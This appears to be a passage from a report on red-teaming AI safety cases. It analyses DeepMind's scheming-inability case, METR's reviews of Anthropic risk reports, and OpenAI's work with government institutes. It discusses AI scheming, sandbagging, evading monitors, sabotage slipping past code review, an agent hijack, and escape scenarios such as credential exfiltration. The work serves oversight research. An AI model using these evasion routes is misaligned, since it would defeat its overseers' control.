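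The analysis also covers skilled attackers and, unlike the formula for detection power above, allows for an acceptable system that sometimes produces a break. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the chance of a break if the system is unsafe and the chance if it is acceptable. With chances of 90% and 10%, one clean campaign provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts from a fixed test suite for a 0.1% harm rate. If both chances are 90%, a clean result provides no evidence. A test that can't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones can therefore still produce a high attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also examines when such rates count as measurements of safety.

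Miscounting trials is a common error. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the attempts aren't independent. The shutdown drill is also one trial, no matter how many times the sales director calls.

Choosing the target from an argument doesn't change this arithmetic, so a rate claim still needs just as large a sample. But the choice can make a test much better at distinguishing the two hypotheses. In the invented figures used earlier for the shutdown drill, a company that would act promptly passes an ordinary drill 95% of the time, and one that would stall passes it 90% of the time. For a costly, unannounced drill, the rates are 80% and 20%. One pass in the costly drill therefore gives as much evidence of promptness as about 26 independent passes in the ordinary one. A failure in the costly drill isn't conclusive,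 since a prompt company fails it one time in five. Starting from even odds, a failure leaves a 20% chance that the company would in fact act promptly.

The argument can also partly solve the problem of testing for rare harms. Testers can't wait for a billion-dollar attack, but they can stage the conditions that would let one continue, such as a late alert or a hesitant executive. These failures might be common even though the catastrophe is rare. However, the conclusion then depends on the argument having identified the right conditions.

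### Claims that behaviour can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that red-teaming cannot verify some claims, however well it is done. For each of 21 AI laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compared the model access that the accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators normally get. They call the difference the audit gap, and they found one in all seven of the main cases they discuss. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, came closest to having no gap, because many of its claims concern measurable properties such as bias and robustness.

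The ratings are less well supported than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts, and they don't apply their rule consistently. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, accepts developers' own test results and documents, which require only the two lightest levels of access. The law still receives the worst rating, because such evidence can't support the claims developers have to make. A reviewer of an assurance argument looks for the same kind of gap between claim and evidence.

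Their main argument concerns claims that a model *lacks* some internal property, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals the objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. Detection power in the formula is then 0, so a clean result leaves confidence unchanged. The argument is strongest for perfect concealment. A model that sometimes reveals the objective gives testers some detection power, but they have no reliable way to know how much.

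Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. They cite a study in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They also cite an exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. As they describe it, that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the data. They accept that these methods are too immature to settle such claims alone.

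Their objection has little force against tests of D1 and D2, because we can observe how long an alert takes and whether executives obey the protocol. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural evidence is often adequate for such narrow claims. The main danger with these tests is that people recognise them as tests.

For a claim that a model has no hidden objective, the objection stands even if the reviewers chose the target perfectly. They can still see from the argument that its conclusion depends on this claim before they spend months on attacks. The developer could then look for internal evidence, or change the argument to rely on safeguards that would work even if the model had such an objective. A red team can attack those safeguards directly, for instance by having people or another model play a hostile system. Seth and Sankarapu point out that this answers a different question, since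 it limits the risk only while the safeguards hold. But whether the safeguards would hold may be the more useful question for a deployment decision, and testers have a realistic chance of finding out if they wouldn't.

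## Applying the method to Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

A model schemes when it covertly pursues an objective that its developer did not intend. Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective, so Google DeepMind instead argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Mary Phuong and colleagues published the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Outside reviewers have since examined the argument but did not test the system.

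### The argument

The argument is about two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight without raising suspicion. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use the relevant details of its own deployment. In outline, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
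2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Unlike the first premise, the second has some redundancy, because one missing capability is enough to make it true. The first depends more on the organisation around the model than on the model itself.

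Phuong and colleagues considered three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. They set the required level of stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. They reasoned that companies' oversight of staff has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would have to match those people's skill to do the same. The diagram of the safety case therefore includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm".

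### The evaluations

The evidence for the second premise is five stealth evaluations and eleven situational-awareness evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one stealth task in which the model works as a customer-support agent. It can resolve tickets faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In other tasks, the model must hide evidence of its actions, get forbidden content past a monitor, or steer a person's decision unnoticed.

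In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks, the model can't finish its work unless it detects a restriction in a configuration file, such as an output length limit, and changes the file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, solved three of the eleven situational-awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. The report gives no result for the fifth stealth task. Google DeepMind says these scores are broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models and concludes that Gemini 3 Pro lacks the necessary competence in both areas. It calls this approach to misalignment exploratory and has not tied the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

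The comparison with people is less reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to do worse than humans on the stealth tasks, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that it did better on two of the five. In the decision-sabotage task, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Google DeepMind acknowledged that there were few human participants and that their scores were noisy.

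### What the reviewers did

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* appeared in April 2026 and took six reviewers about four person-months. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the framework they applied. Some of their complaints, such as missing side-claims and breaches of the CAE rules, therefore partly concern whether the safety case follows a method its authors had not adopted.

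The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Their combined lists already included many of the concerns in the final review. They then examined the scope. The case doesn't define severe harm, so they adopted a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case also covers "internal deployment" without making clear whether that means Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

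Next, the reviewers modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including prompts, memory, tools, monitors, logs and the people who approve the work. They say the evaluations test only one of these, the language model itself. This is slightly overstated, at least for the later tests, because Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3 Pro with software that helped it plan and reflect. But that software is not the same as the memory, permissions and monitors of a working deployment.

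The reviewers also found several routes to severe harm that need neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and open internet access. The agent finds valuable credentials, sends them outside and sets itself up on an external server. In another, an engineer's coding agent changes some server settings, a colleague approves the change, and the settings later cause cascading failures for cloud customers. In both cases, human error gives the agent the access it needs.

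Two reviewers checked the logic of every step and listed twenty defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged. Several of the new ones are reasons to doubt that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth. A model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and a model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks *both* capabilities. That would remove the redundancy in the second premise but would not address the routes that need neither capability.

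### The claim about ordinary oversight

The review's most important finding concerns the claim about people under default oversight. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, and no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data.

The comparison between AI agents and staff works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, companies oversee agents at least as closely as staff, and agents are like staff in the ways that matter for oversight. Google DeepMind's defeaters challenge the last two conditions. AI agents can act faster than people and produce more code than people can review, and a company has economic reasons to supervise them less.

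The reviewers challenge the first condition with past incidents, two of which they describe in detail:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the headline of the article they cite says "up to £2.3bn".
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

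They also cite Société Générale, a French bank that lost about €4.9 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, but the other two losses are above it. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm.

Although the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, they are relevant to scheming because they show that one bad change can get through a company's ordinary controls and do enormous damage. Someone who wanted to cause that damage could submit the same kind of change, and would not need to be highly skilled at concealment. The incidents don't show how often such an attempt would succeed, or whether Google's controls are better than CrowdStrike's. Like D1 in the running example, they make the claim doubtful without measuring the developer's own performance.

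### How far the evaluations support the second premise

The reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the evaluations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks. | Moderate |
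| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment. | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably find and lift restrictions in tasks like these. | Moderate |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. | Weak |

Other explanations for the failures weaken this support. A model might understand its situation but lack the persistence or skill to edit the right file. It might also learn about its surroundings gradually, through memory and repeated sessions, whereas most of the tasks last a single session. The reviewers count the eleven situational-awareness tasks as roughly three distinct tests. Among the stealth tasks, they give most weight to covering tracks and evading the monitor. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so helped them think it through, but they didn't find the ratings themselves directly useful.

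### Three counter-cases

None of the reviewers' three counter-cases tries to show that severe harm will occur, only that the safety case doesn't justify ruling it out.

The first counter-case is against using the evaluations. Its six sub-arguments are that (1) the model may have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed), (2) the situational-awareness tasks are too narrow, (3) the stealth evidence is weaker than it appears, (4) tests of outward behaviour can't provide enough assurance for such high stakes, (5) the tasks measure what the model does and not what it knows, and (6) nobody has argued that this type of evidence is sufficient. The reviewers treat any one of these, if strong, as enough to make the counter-case. The fourth would apply to any severe-harm claim that rests on behavioural tests, because it relies on the standard of industries that require failure probabilities of around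 one in a billion, which such tests could not establish.

The second counter-case challenges the reliance on human oversight, and it is the most useful of the three for a red team. According to it, the safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene, or how they would switch the model off. Reviewers may also tire, trust the model too much or ignore frequent alerts. And if AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools, they could sabotage the oversight.

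The third counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation that runs it. A test of one version may not apply to the next, and the model may be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Commercial pressure may override safety decisions, and the staff may lack the competence or culture to catch mistakes. Any of these problems could undermine the safety case's conclusion even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed every stealth task.

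### A possible research paper, judged as a deployment case

The reviewers acknowledge that they judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although it may have been only exploratory research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the reviewers could not determine whether it influenced the model's release. They praise the safety case's clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the evaluations, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

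It seems fair to hold the case to the deployment standard, because Google DeepMind has since used the same reasoning to help interpret a safety finding. If the case was only research, criticising it for lacking a hazard log is harsh. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind responded that severe real-world harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

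### Four findings and how to test them

The reviewers recommend collecting evidence on oversight in realistic conditions and evaluating the whole deployed agent, but don't design the tests. The application below is new, and nobody has run the tests it describes. It sorts four of the findings by whether a test of the system could settle them.

| Finding | Could a system test settle it? | What to measure | What would remain |
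|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not define severe harm or internal deployment. | No. Google DeepMind has to decide. | Nothing until then | Whether the chosen limits are acceptable |
| Nobody has shown that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. | Largely, for a named deployment | How much planted sabotage gets through, and what staff do about the sabotage they catch | Forms of sabotage the testers did not think of |
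| The deployment may supply awareness or stealth that the model lacks. | Yes, for one configuration | Tasks solved by the deployed agent, compared with the research set-up | Later changes to tools, memory or permissions |
| The model may have sandbagged. | No | At most, how often the tests expose models trained to underperform | Underperformance that leaves no trace |

Google DeepMind and the testers have to agree on definitions, including a threshold for severe harm, before testing. Otherwise, if a planted change would have caused an outage costing $300 million, the testers could call it a break while Google DeepMind could say that the test had no bearing on severe harm.

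**Testing oversight.** Testers would submit harmless stand-ins for sabotage among the ordinary changes that staff review. One stand-in might switch off logging in a copy of a system, with a hidden block to keep the change from reaching users. They would submit half under the names of cooperating engineers and half as the work of an AI agent. The first half would test whether ordinary oversight stops sabotage by people, and comparing the two halves would test whether it works as well on AI. Repeating the test during a busy week would show whether reviewers miss more when they have more code to read.

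The testers should also record what happens after reviewers catch a sabotaged change. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of these changes and an agent makes 100 independent attempts. If the reviewers treat each catch as an ordinary bug and send it back, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one change through. If they suspend the agent at the first catch, it succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, a 1% chance. But if 100 copies of the agent submit one change each at the same moment, the chance is 63% again. A company would probably suspect an employee who kept submitting dangerous changes, but staff may be used to AI agents making mistakes.

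Existing tests cover part of this. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes coding tasks that give later Gemini models a chance to commit sabotage. In one, the model reviews changes that include an upgrade to a scheming monitor, and could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. These tasks measure whether a model attempts sabotage. Testing the oversight claim would require showing the sabotaged code to the real reviewers and seeing whether they caught it.

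The testers would give the deployed agent the same kinds of stealth and situational-awareness tasks as in the research set-up, this time with its usual prompts, memory, documents and permissions, over several sessions. They would then remove these aids one at a time to see which ones affect its performance. They should also check whether the monitors detect a series of individually harmless actions that adds up to something dangerous. If the agent solves many more tasks than it did in the research set-up, the original results are a poor guide to deployment. If it doesn't, that finding applies only to the configuration tested.

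A team that started from the model instead of the argument would probably have written more stealth tasks. These could have strengthened the second premise but would not have affected the first. As an invented example, suppose confidence is 0.5 in the first premise and 0.8 in the second. The product rule gives 0.4 for the conclusion. Perfect capability tests would raise this only to 0.5, while evidence that raised confidence in the first premise to 0.9 would raise it to 0.72 without any more capability tests.

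The first premise may also be false. If it is, testing cannot make it true, and the developer would need a different argument.

### The same doubts in a different argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) tries to build one. Two of the external reviewers co-wrote it, so it continues their work and is not an independent check on it. Its example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants the company to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

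RobotCorp can't adopt Google DeepMind's safety case as is. RobotCorp has a much lower threshold for unacceptable harm, a loss of $10 million or a single death, and would be buying the model without Google's oversight, on which the original argument depends. The August paper suggests that the supposed inability argument was actually a control argument.

The new case has three branches. The first keeps the claim that the model is unable to scheme, although according to the paper, this claim is expected to be dropped from later versions. The second relies on physical limits that stop the robots from causing harm even if their code is bad. The third relies on checks that catch harmful code before it enters the product. Together they are supposed to keep the probability of unacceptable harm from scheming through product code below 1 in 40,000 over three months.

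For the third branch, RobotCorp withdraws the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because no measurement could provide evidence against it. It instead makes a claim that testers can check, which is that its controls catch at least a set proportion of sabotage attempts by an adversary who codes as well as the company's best reviewer and knows exactly how the review process works. Automated tools running on systems the agent can't alter check every change, and two people review any change that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation.

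This changes how much the old defeaters matter. One defeater, that AI systems differ from people in speed and output, undermines a premise the original argument needs. The August paper rates it "Low" in the new case, because the argument no longer assumes that people and AI are alike. Another defeater, that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, is still rated "High" for the inability branch but doesn't apply to the other two. Code checks examine what the agent writes, regardless of how it behaved in earlier evaluations.

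A low rating here doesn't mean anyone has shown that the oversight works. The paper also cancels the doubt that the agent will produce more code than reviewers can read. That seems too generous, because two people still have to review every safety-relevant change. The doubt about agents acting faster than oversight remains open.

A new serious doubt is that the code checks may share a cause of failure. The code-check and physical-limit branches may share one too. If the code checks missed one sabotage attempt in 200 and the physical limits failed to contain one in 200, an attempt would have a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing harm, but only if the failures were independent. An agent that could alter both the code and the robots' safety settings would make that calculation invalid. RobotCorp's red team should therefore look for such access before it tests each branch separately.

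The plan for gathering evidence already includes some argument-directed testing. Testers would spread an exploit over two to five separate changes to see whether the checks detect the connection. A red team would also attack the automated tools repeatedly, learning after each attempt what the tools had rejected. None of this evidence exists yet, so the paper changes the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the controls.

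The August paper casts doubt on whether inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models. It cites the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google DeepMind also now describes controls for its own models, saying that it monitors Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning and actions and stops execution when necessary. A safety case that relied on this monitoring would need evidence of how often it misses sabotage and how quickly it stops the model, and a red team could measure both.

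## Who does the work and what access they need

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from a published paper. This was enough to find weak points in the case but not to test Google's oversight. Argument-directed testing needs people who can read an argument closely and people who can attack a working organisation, and both groups depend on the developer for access.

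### Dividing the work between teams

The simplest arrangement is a single team that reads the argument and then attacks the system. It needs no handover, and its members can reread the argument whenever a test gives an unexpected result. However, any misreading of the argument carries over into the tests. Suppose the team takes "offline" to mean that the public app is unavailable. It designs the shutdown drill around the app, sees the app go down on time and passes the shutdown claim while business customers are still connected. A single team also has an interest in confirming its own doubts. After arguing for weeks that executives would stall, its members may interpret any slow response as stalling.

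If there are two teams, the reviewers write down the claim, its negation and the results that would settle the doubt, then hand these to the testers. Having the testers first restate the claim in their own words may expose ambiguities, such as who is supposed to be offline. The reviewers should leave out how likely they think the doubt is to be right, so that the testers don't know which result to expect. But the testers still inherit the reviewers' choice of targets and any assumption the reviewers overlooked.

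A red team can also attack the system before seeing the argument, then read the argument to work out which claims its results affect. A team that attacks first may find a failure that nobody wrote a claim about, but it may also waste weeks testing the model's refusals when the argument doesn't depend on them.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team reads, then attacks | Fastest | Low, because the team tests its own doubts | Whatever the team misses in the text, it also misses in the tests |
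| Two teams with a written handover | Slower, with questions going back and forth | Testers can judge results for themselves, but reviewers choose the targets | Testers may catch a misread claim, but probably not a missing one |
| Red team attacks before reading | Slowest if it has to test again after reading | High until the team reads the argument | Fewer, unless testers and reviewers have the same background |

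Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements in an experiment, so the table rests on reasoning alone. A sensible combination is for testers to start without the argument while reviewers read it, and for the reviewers to hand over their targets later. The two jobs run in parallel, so this adds little time to the schedule. Any test that the team can't repeat, such as the surprise shutdown drill, should wait for the handover.

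### Forming a view before reading the developer's

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends asking the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers should identify the weakest parts themselves before reading the answer. The paper gives similar advice about the routes to harm and the strength of the evidence, and recommends that reviewers work individually before any group discussion. Otherwise they may adopt the developer's view or that of the first colleague to speak.

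This order also produces two lists that the team can compare. In the running example, the developer might list D2 (pressure on decision makers) and a monitoring feed that often fails on Sundays. The reviewers might list D1 (slow detection), D2 and the possibility that attackers keep the malicious code. Only staff would know about the feed's failures. The developer overlooked or left out the two doubts that appear only on the reviewers' list, so those deserve attention. Reviewers who had read the developer's list first could not tell how much they would have found without it.

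### What each task needs

Different parts of the work need different access, and a developer can grant some of it without the rest.

| Task | Access needed | Example from the seven-day argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and negating claims | The full argument, with its definitions, purpose and period of validity | The wording of the three deadlines and of the $1 billion claim |
| Finding unwritten assumptions | A model of the system, showing its components, permissions and decision makers | A diagram showing that business customers connect through a separate service |
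| Comparing evidence with claims | The evidence files, not just a summary | The log of the earlier drill, with the time of each action |
| Designing and running a test | The deployed configuration, and permission to interfere with it | The feeds and detection rules that the monitoring desk uses now |
| Explaining a result | The staff who operate the system | The analyst who closed the alert |

It is easy to forget that test results can go out of date. If the developer replaces its detection tools in March, a test from February may provide no evidence about the system now running. Testers should record the configuration they attacked, and the assurance argument should include a list of the changes that would invalidate it.

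Contact with the developer's staff can also save time. The Google DeepMind reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system model and risk analysis before spending more time on the review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In them, Anthropic argues that its Claude models pose little risk of certain kinds, so reviewing the reports is close to reviewing a safety case.

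For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, internal test data and a draft critique by one of its own teams. The report argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and METR agreed. Near the start, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, similar to one it had used for OpenAI's GPT-5. Borrowing from a review of another company's model is one way to avoid taking every question from the argument under review.

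One assumption on the checklist was that training had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its reasoning. This matters because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. METR weakened the assumption by asking for details, without attacking the system. In response, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

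METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially.

In this review, METR used the written argument to choose many of its questions, but didn't follow up with an attack. METR wanted to know how accurate Anthropic's monitors were and briefly considered testing them with its own dataset of AI behaviour. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the dataset didn't closely match the ones the monitors were meant to detect. That was a good reason to drop this test, but without it METR had to rely on Anthropic's evidence about the monitors.

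METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) came closer to argument-directed testing. It covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR recommended red-teaming the monitoring of Anthropic's coding agent, the scanning of training environments for bad incentives, and the review of code changes, and the report's argument relies on safeguards of this kind. But the review doesn't report any such red-teaming. METR's judgement did draw on its measurements of the model's capabilities, but it hadn't collected them for the review.

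The same review shows why testers should question staff directly. Anthropic argued that the model could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, and cited a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could. Five of them had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

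METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, but does not connect the exercise to a written argument or make clear how its targets were chosen. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A red team could draw targets from a finding like this, although METR's summary doesn't describe anyone doing so.

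Developers don't always ask for external review. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

### What confidentiality removes

Reviewers usually get access to confidential information by promising not to share it, which can limit what they hand over to testers. In 2025, Anthropic at first let only a small group within METR see the draft report, though it later relaxed the rule. Under a similar rule, reviewers in the running example might be allowed to tell testers to replay an attack at night but not to tell them that the night-time feed is unreliable. The testers would then struggle to interpret what they saw.

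Confidentiality also hides the reasons for a conclusion. The public can read METR's 2025 checklist but not Anthropic's answers. In the March 2026 review, METR said the five passages missing from the public report had little influence on its conclusions. Private correspondence had more influence, since METR downgraded its concern about whether training environments rewarded power-seeking from significant to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results. Readers learn that an automated scan failed on 4% of the environments and that people did a basic check of those, but they can't see the check itself.

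Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March review. METR only rephrased one minor point to protect confidential details, but it wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to redactions. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published.

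Developers have good reason for some of this secrecy, because an assurance argument with its weak points marked would be useful to attackers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that developers should at least disclose that further evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where they can. The developer in the running example could hide the names of its intelligence feeds but publish the detection claim and its side-claim, and outsiders could still raise D1. If the developer also removed the claims, outsiders would not know there was anything to test.

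It also helps if reviewers state how much the redacted information matters to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, opens with a statement that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted.

### OpenAI's work with the US and UK institutes

OpenAI's 2025 testing with two government bodies shows how knowledge of a system can help red-teamers attack it. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, this helped the CAISI team understand the system's architecture before they red-teamed the released version.

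CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless because other security measures blocked them. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. This let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the team's success depended on knowing the architecture and how much on skill. But an attack that crosses several components must be easier to find for someone who knows how they fit together.

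The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and had much deeper access. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that testers could examine the others separately. The Institute used its knowledge of the design to create attacks, and its work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned configurations that let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

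This kind of access affects which claims a successful attack refutes. The testers could read the monitors' reasoning, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI had turned off account bans for them. A successful attack under these conditions would refute a claim that no harmful request gets past the monitors, but not a claim that novices can't get past them in a month. Testers should therefore list every advantage they had over the adversary the claim describes.

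OpenAI's account doesn't mention a written safety argument. The Institute would have learned from the policy guidance what counted as misuse, but not which part of a case for release was weakest. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and a team could reasonably choose that target for almost any safeguard. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a later pilot, in which METR and the non-profit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026, and doesn't link that pilot to a written argument either.

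### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has since applied both safety cases and red-teaming to training. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 29 September it published proposed practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

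In the same proposal, OpenAI recommends repeatedly red-teaming the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and every service a model could interact with during training. The attackers would be checkpoints, saved versions of models still in training. The targets are all infrastructure, and the proposal as reported doesn't mention using a safety case to choose among them. OpenAI had begun this kind of red-teaming before it published the proposal.

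By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced new processes, including safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Achieving any of these goals would disprove a claim that any argument about containment would need. But a competent engineer could have chosen the same goals without such an argument, and OpenAI doesn't say that they came from the safety case.

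An attack on a less obvious target would be a clearer sign of argument-directed testing. Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI expected staff to pause the affected activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. A containment argument that relied on this rule would have the same weakness as the shutdown claim in the running example, because both depend on someone stopping expensive work on uncertain evidence. A team working from the argument would send an ambiguous alert at three in the morning and see whether the person on call stopped the run.

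Models are useful attackers because the threat is a similar model. They are poorly suited to testing executives, and using them again raises the risk of sandbagging. A model trying to help its successors escape could report that it had found no way out when it had.

### Arguments written to steer testers away

If the argument decides where testers look, a developer has a reason to write it to influence where they look. There seems to be no documented case of a developer doing this to mislead a red team. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises only the general problem that conflicted incentives can lower the quality of a case developers write for themselves. But the running example shows that misleading a red team in this way would not be difficult.

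| What the developer could write | Effect on the choice of targets | What reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|
| No side-claim about delays between stages | Testers see no statement to attack | List the missing assumptions independently, and ask staff how cases move between teams |
| "Adequate" monitoring instead of a one-day deadline | Testers can't define a failure | Refuse to start until the claim has a number |
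| Ten doubts that the developer already knows it can refute | Testers spend their time where the system is strong | Rank doubts by what would fail if they were right |
| Two monitoring channels described as independent | Neither channel looks load-bearing | Write down everything both channels depend on |
| Shutdown decisions treated as outside the scope | Testers assume that someone else covers them | Ask for the document that does, and for its evidence |

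A developer has an incentive to leave out D2. Writing it down invites an expensive drill, and the shutdown claim counts as unsupported until the drill is over. The developer may avoid both by never mentioning commercial pressure. A developer that believes its executives would never stall will also leave D2 out, in good faith. The result is the same either way, so reviewers can add the missing doubt without first working out the developer's motive.

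Comparing successive versions of an argument takes little effort and can reveal omissions. Anthropic's 2025 report listed claims that had to stay true, including that no other major AI developer was using Claude models at scale. The 2026 report left this claim out. METR objected that the case against sabotage at other AI developers would be substantially weaker if the claim were false. Nothing suggests that Anthropic dropped the claim to avoid scrutiny, but a reviewer with only the newer report might not have noticed the omission.

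Readers also need to see what changed after a review, because a reviewer may drop an issue when the developer supplies evidence or when it deletes the sentence that raised the issue. METR published both versions of its March 2026 review and listed the two significant and six minor issues it had removed after Anthropic revised the report, so readers can check what happened to each. In argument-directed testing, the developer should also have to freeze the text of its argument before testers choose their targets. Otherwise it could move a claim out of scope once it knew what they planned to attack.

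The people who decide on release can give developers a reason to disclose weaknesses by treating a disclosed weakness as a reason to test and an undisclosed one as a reason to send back the whole argument. They would have to allow for honest oversights, because a harsh rule might lead developers to bury the important doubts in a list of hundreds. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend a no-blame culture in which the organisation, not an individual employee, is the author, a protection needed by, for example, an engineer who writes that the chief executive might ignore the shutdown protocol.

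## What argument-directed testing misses and how much effort to keep back

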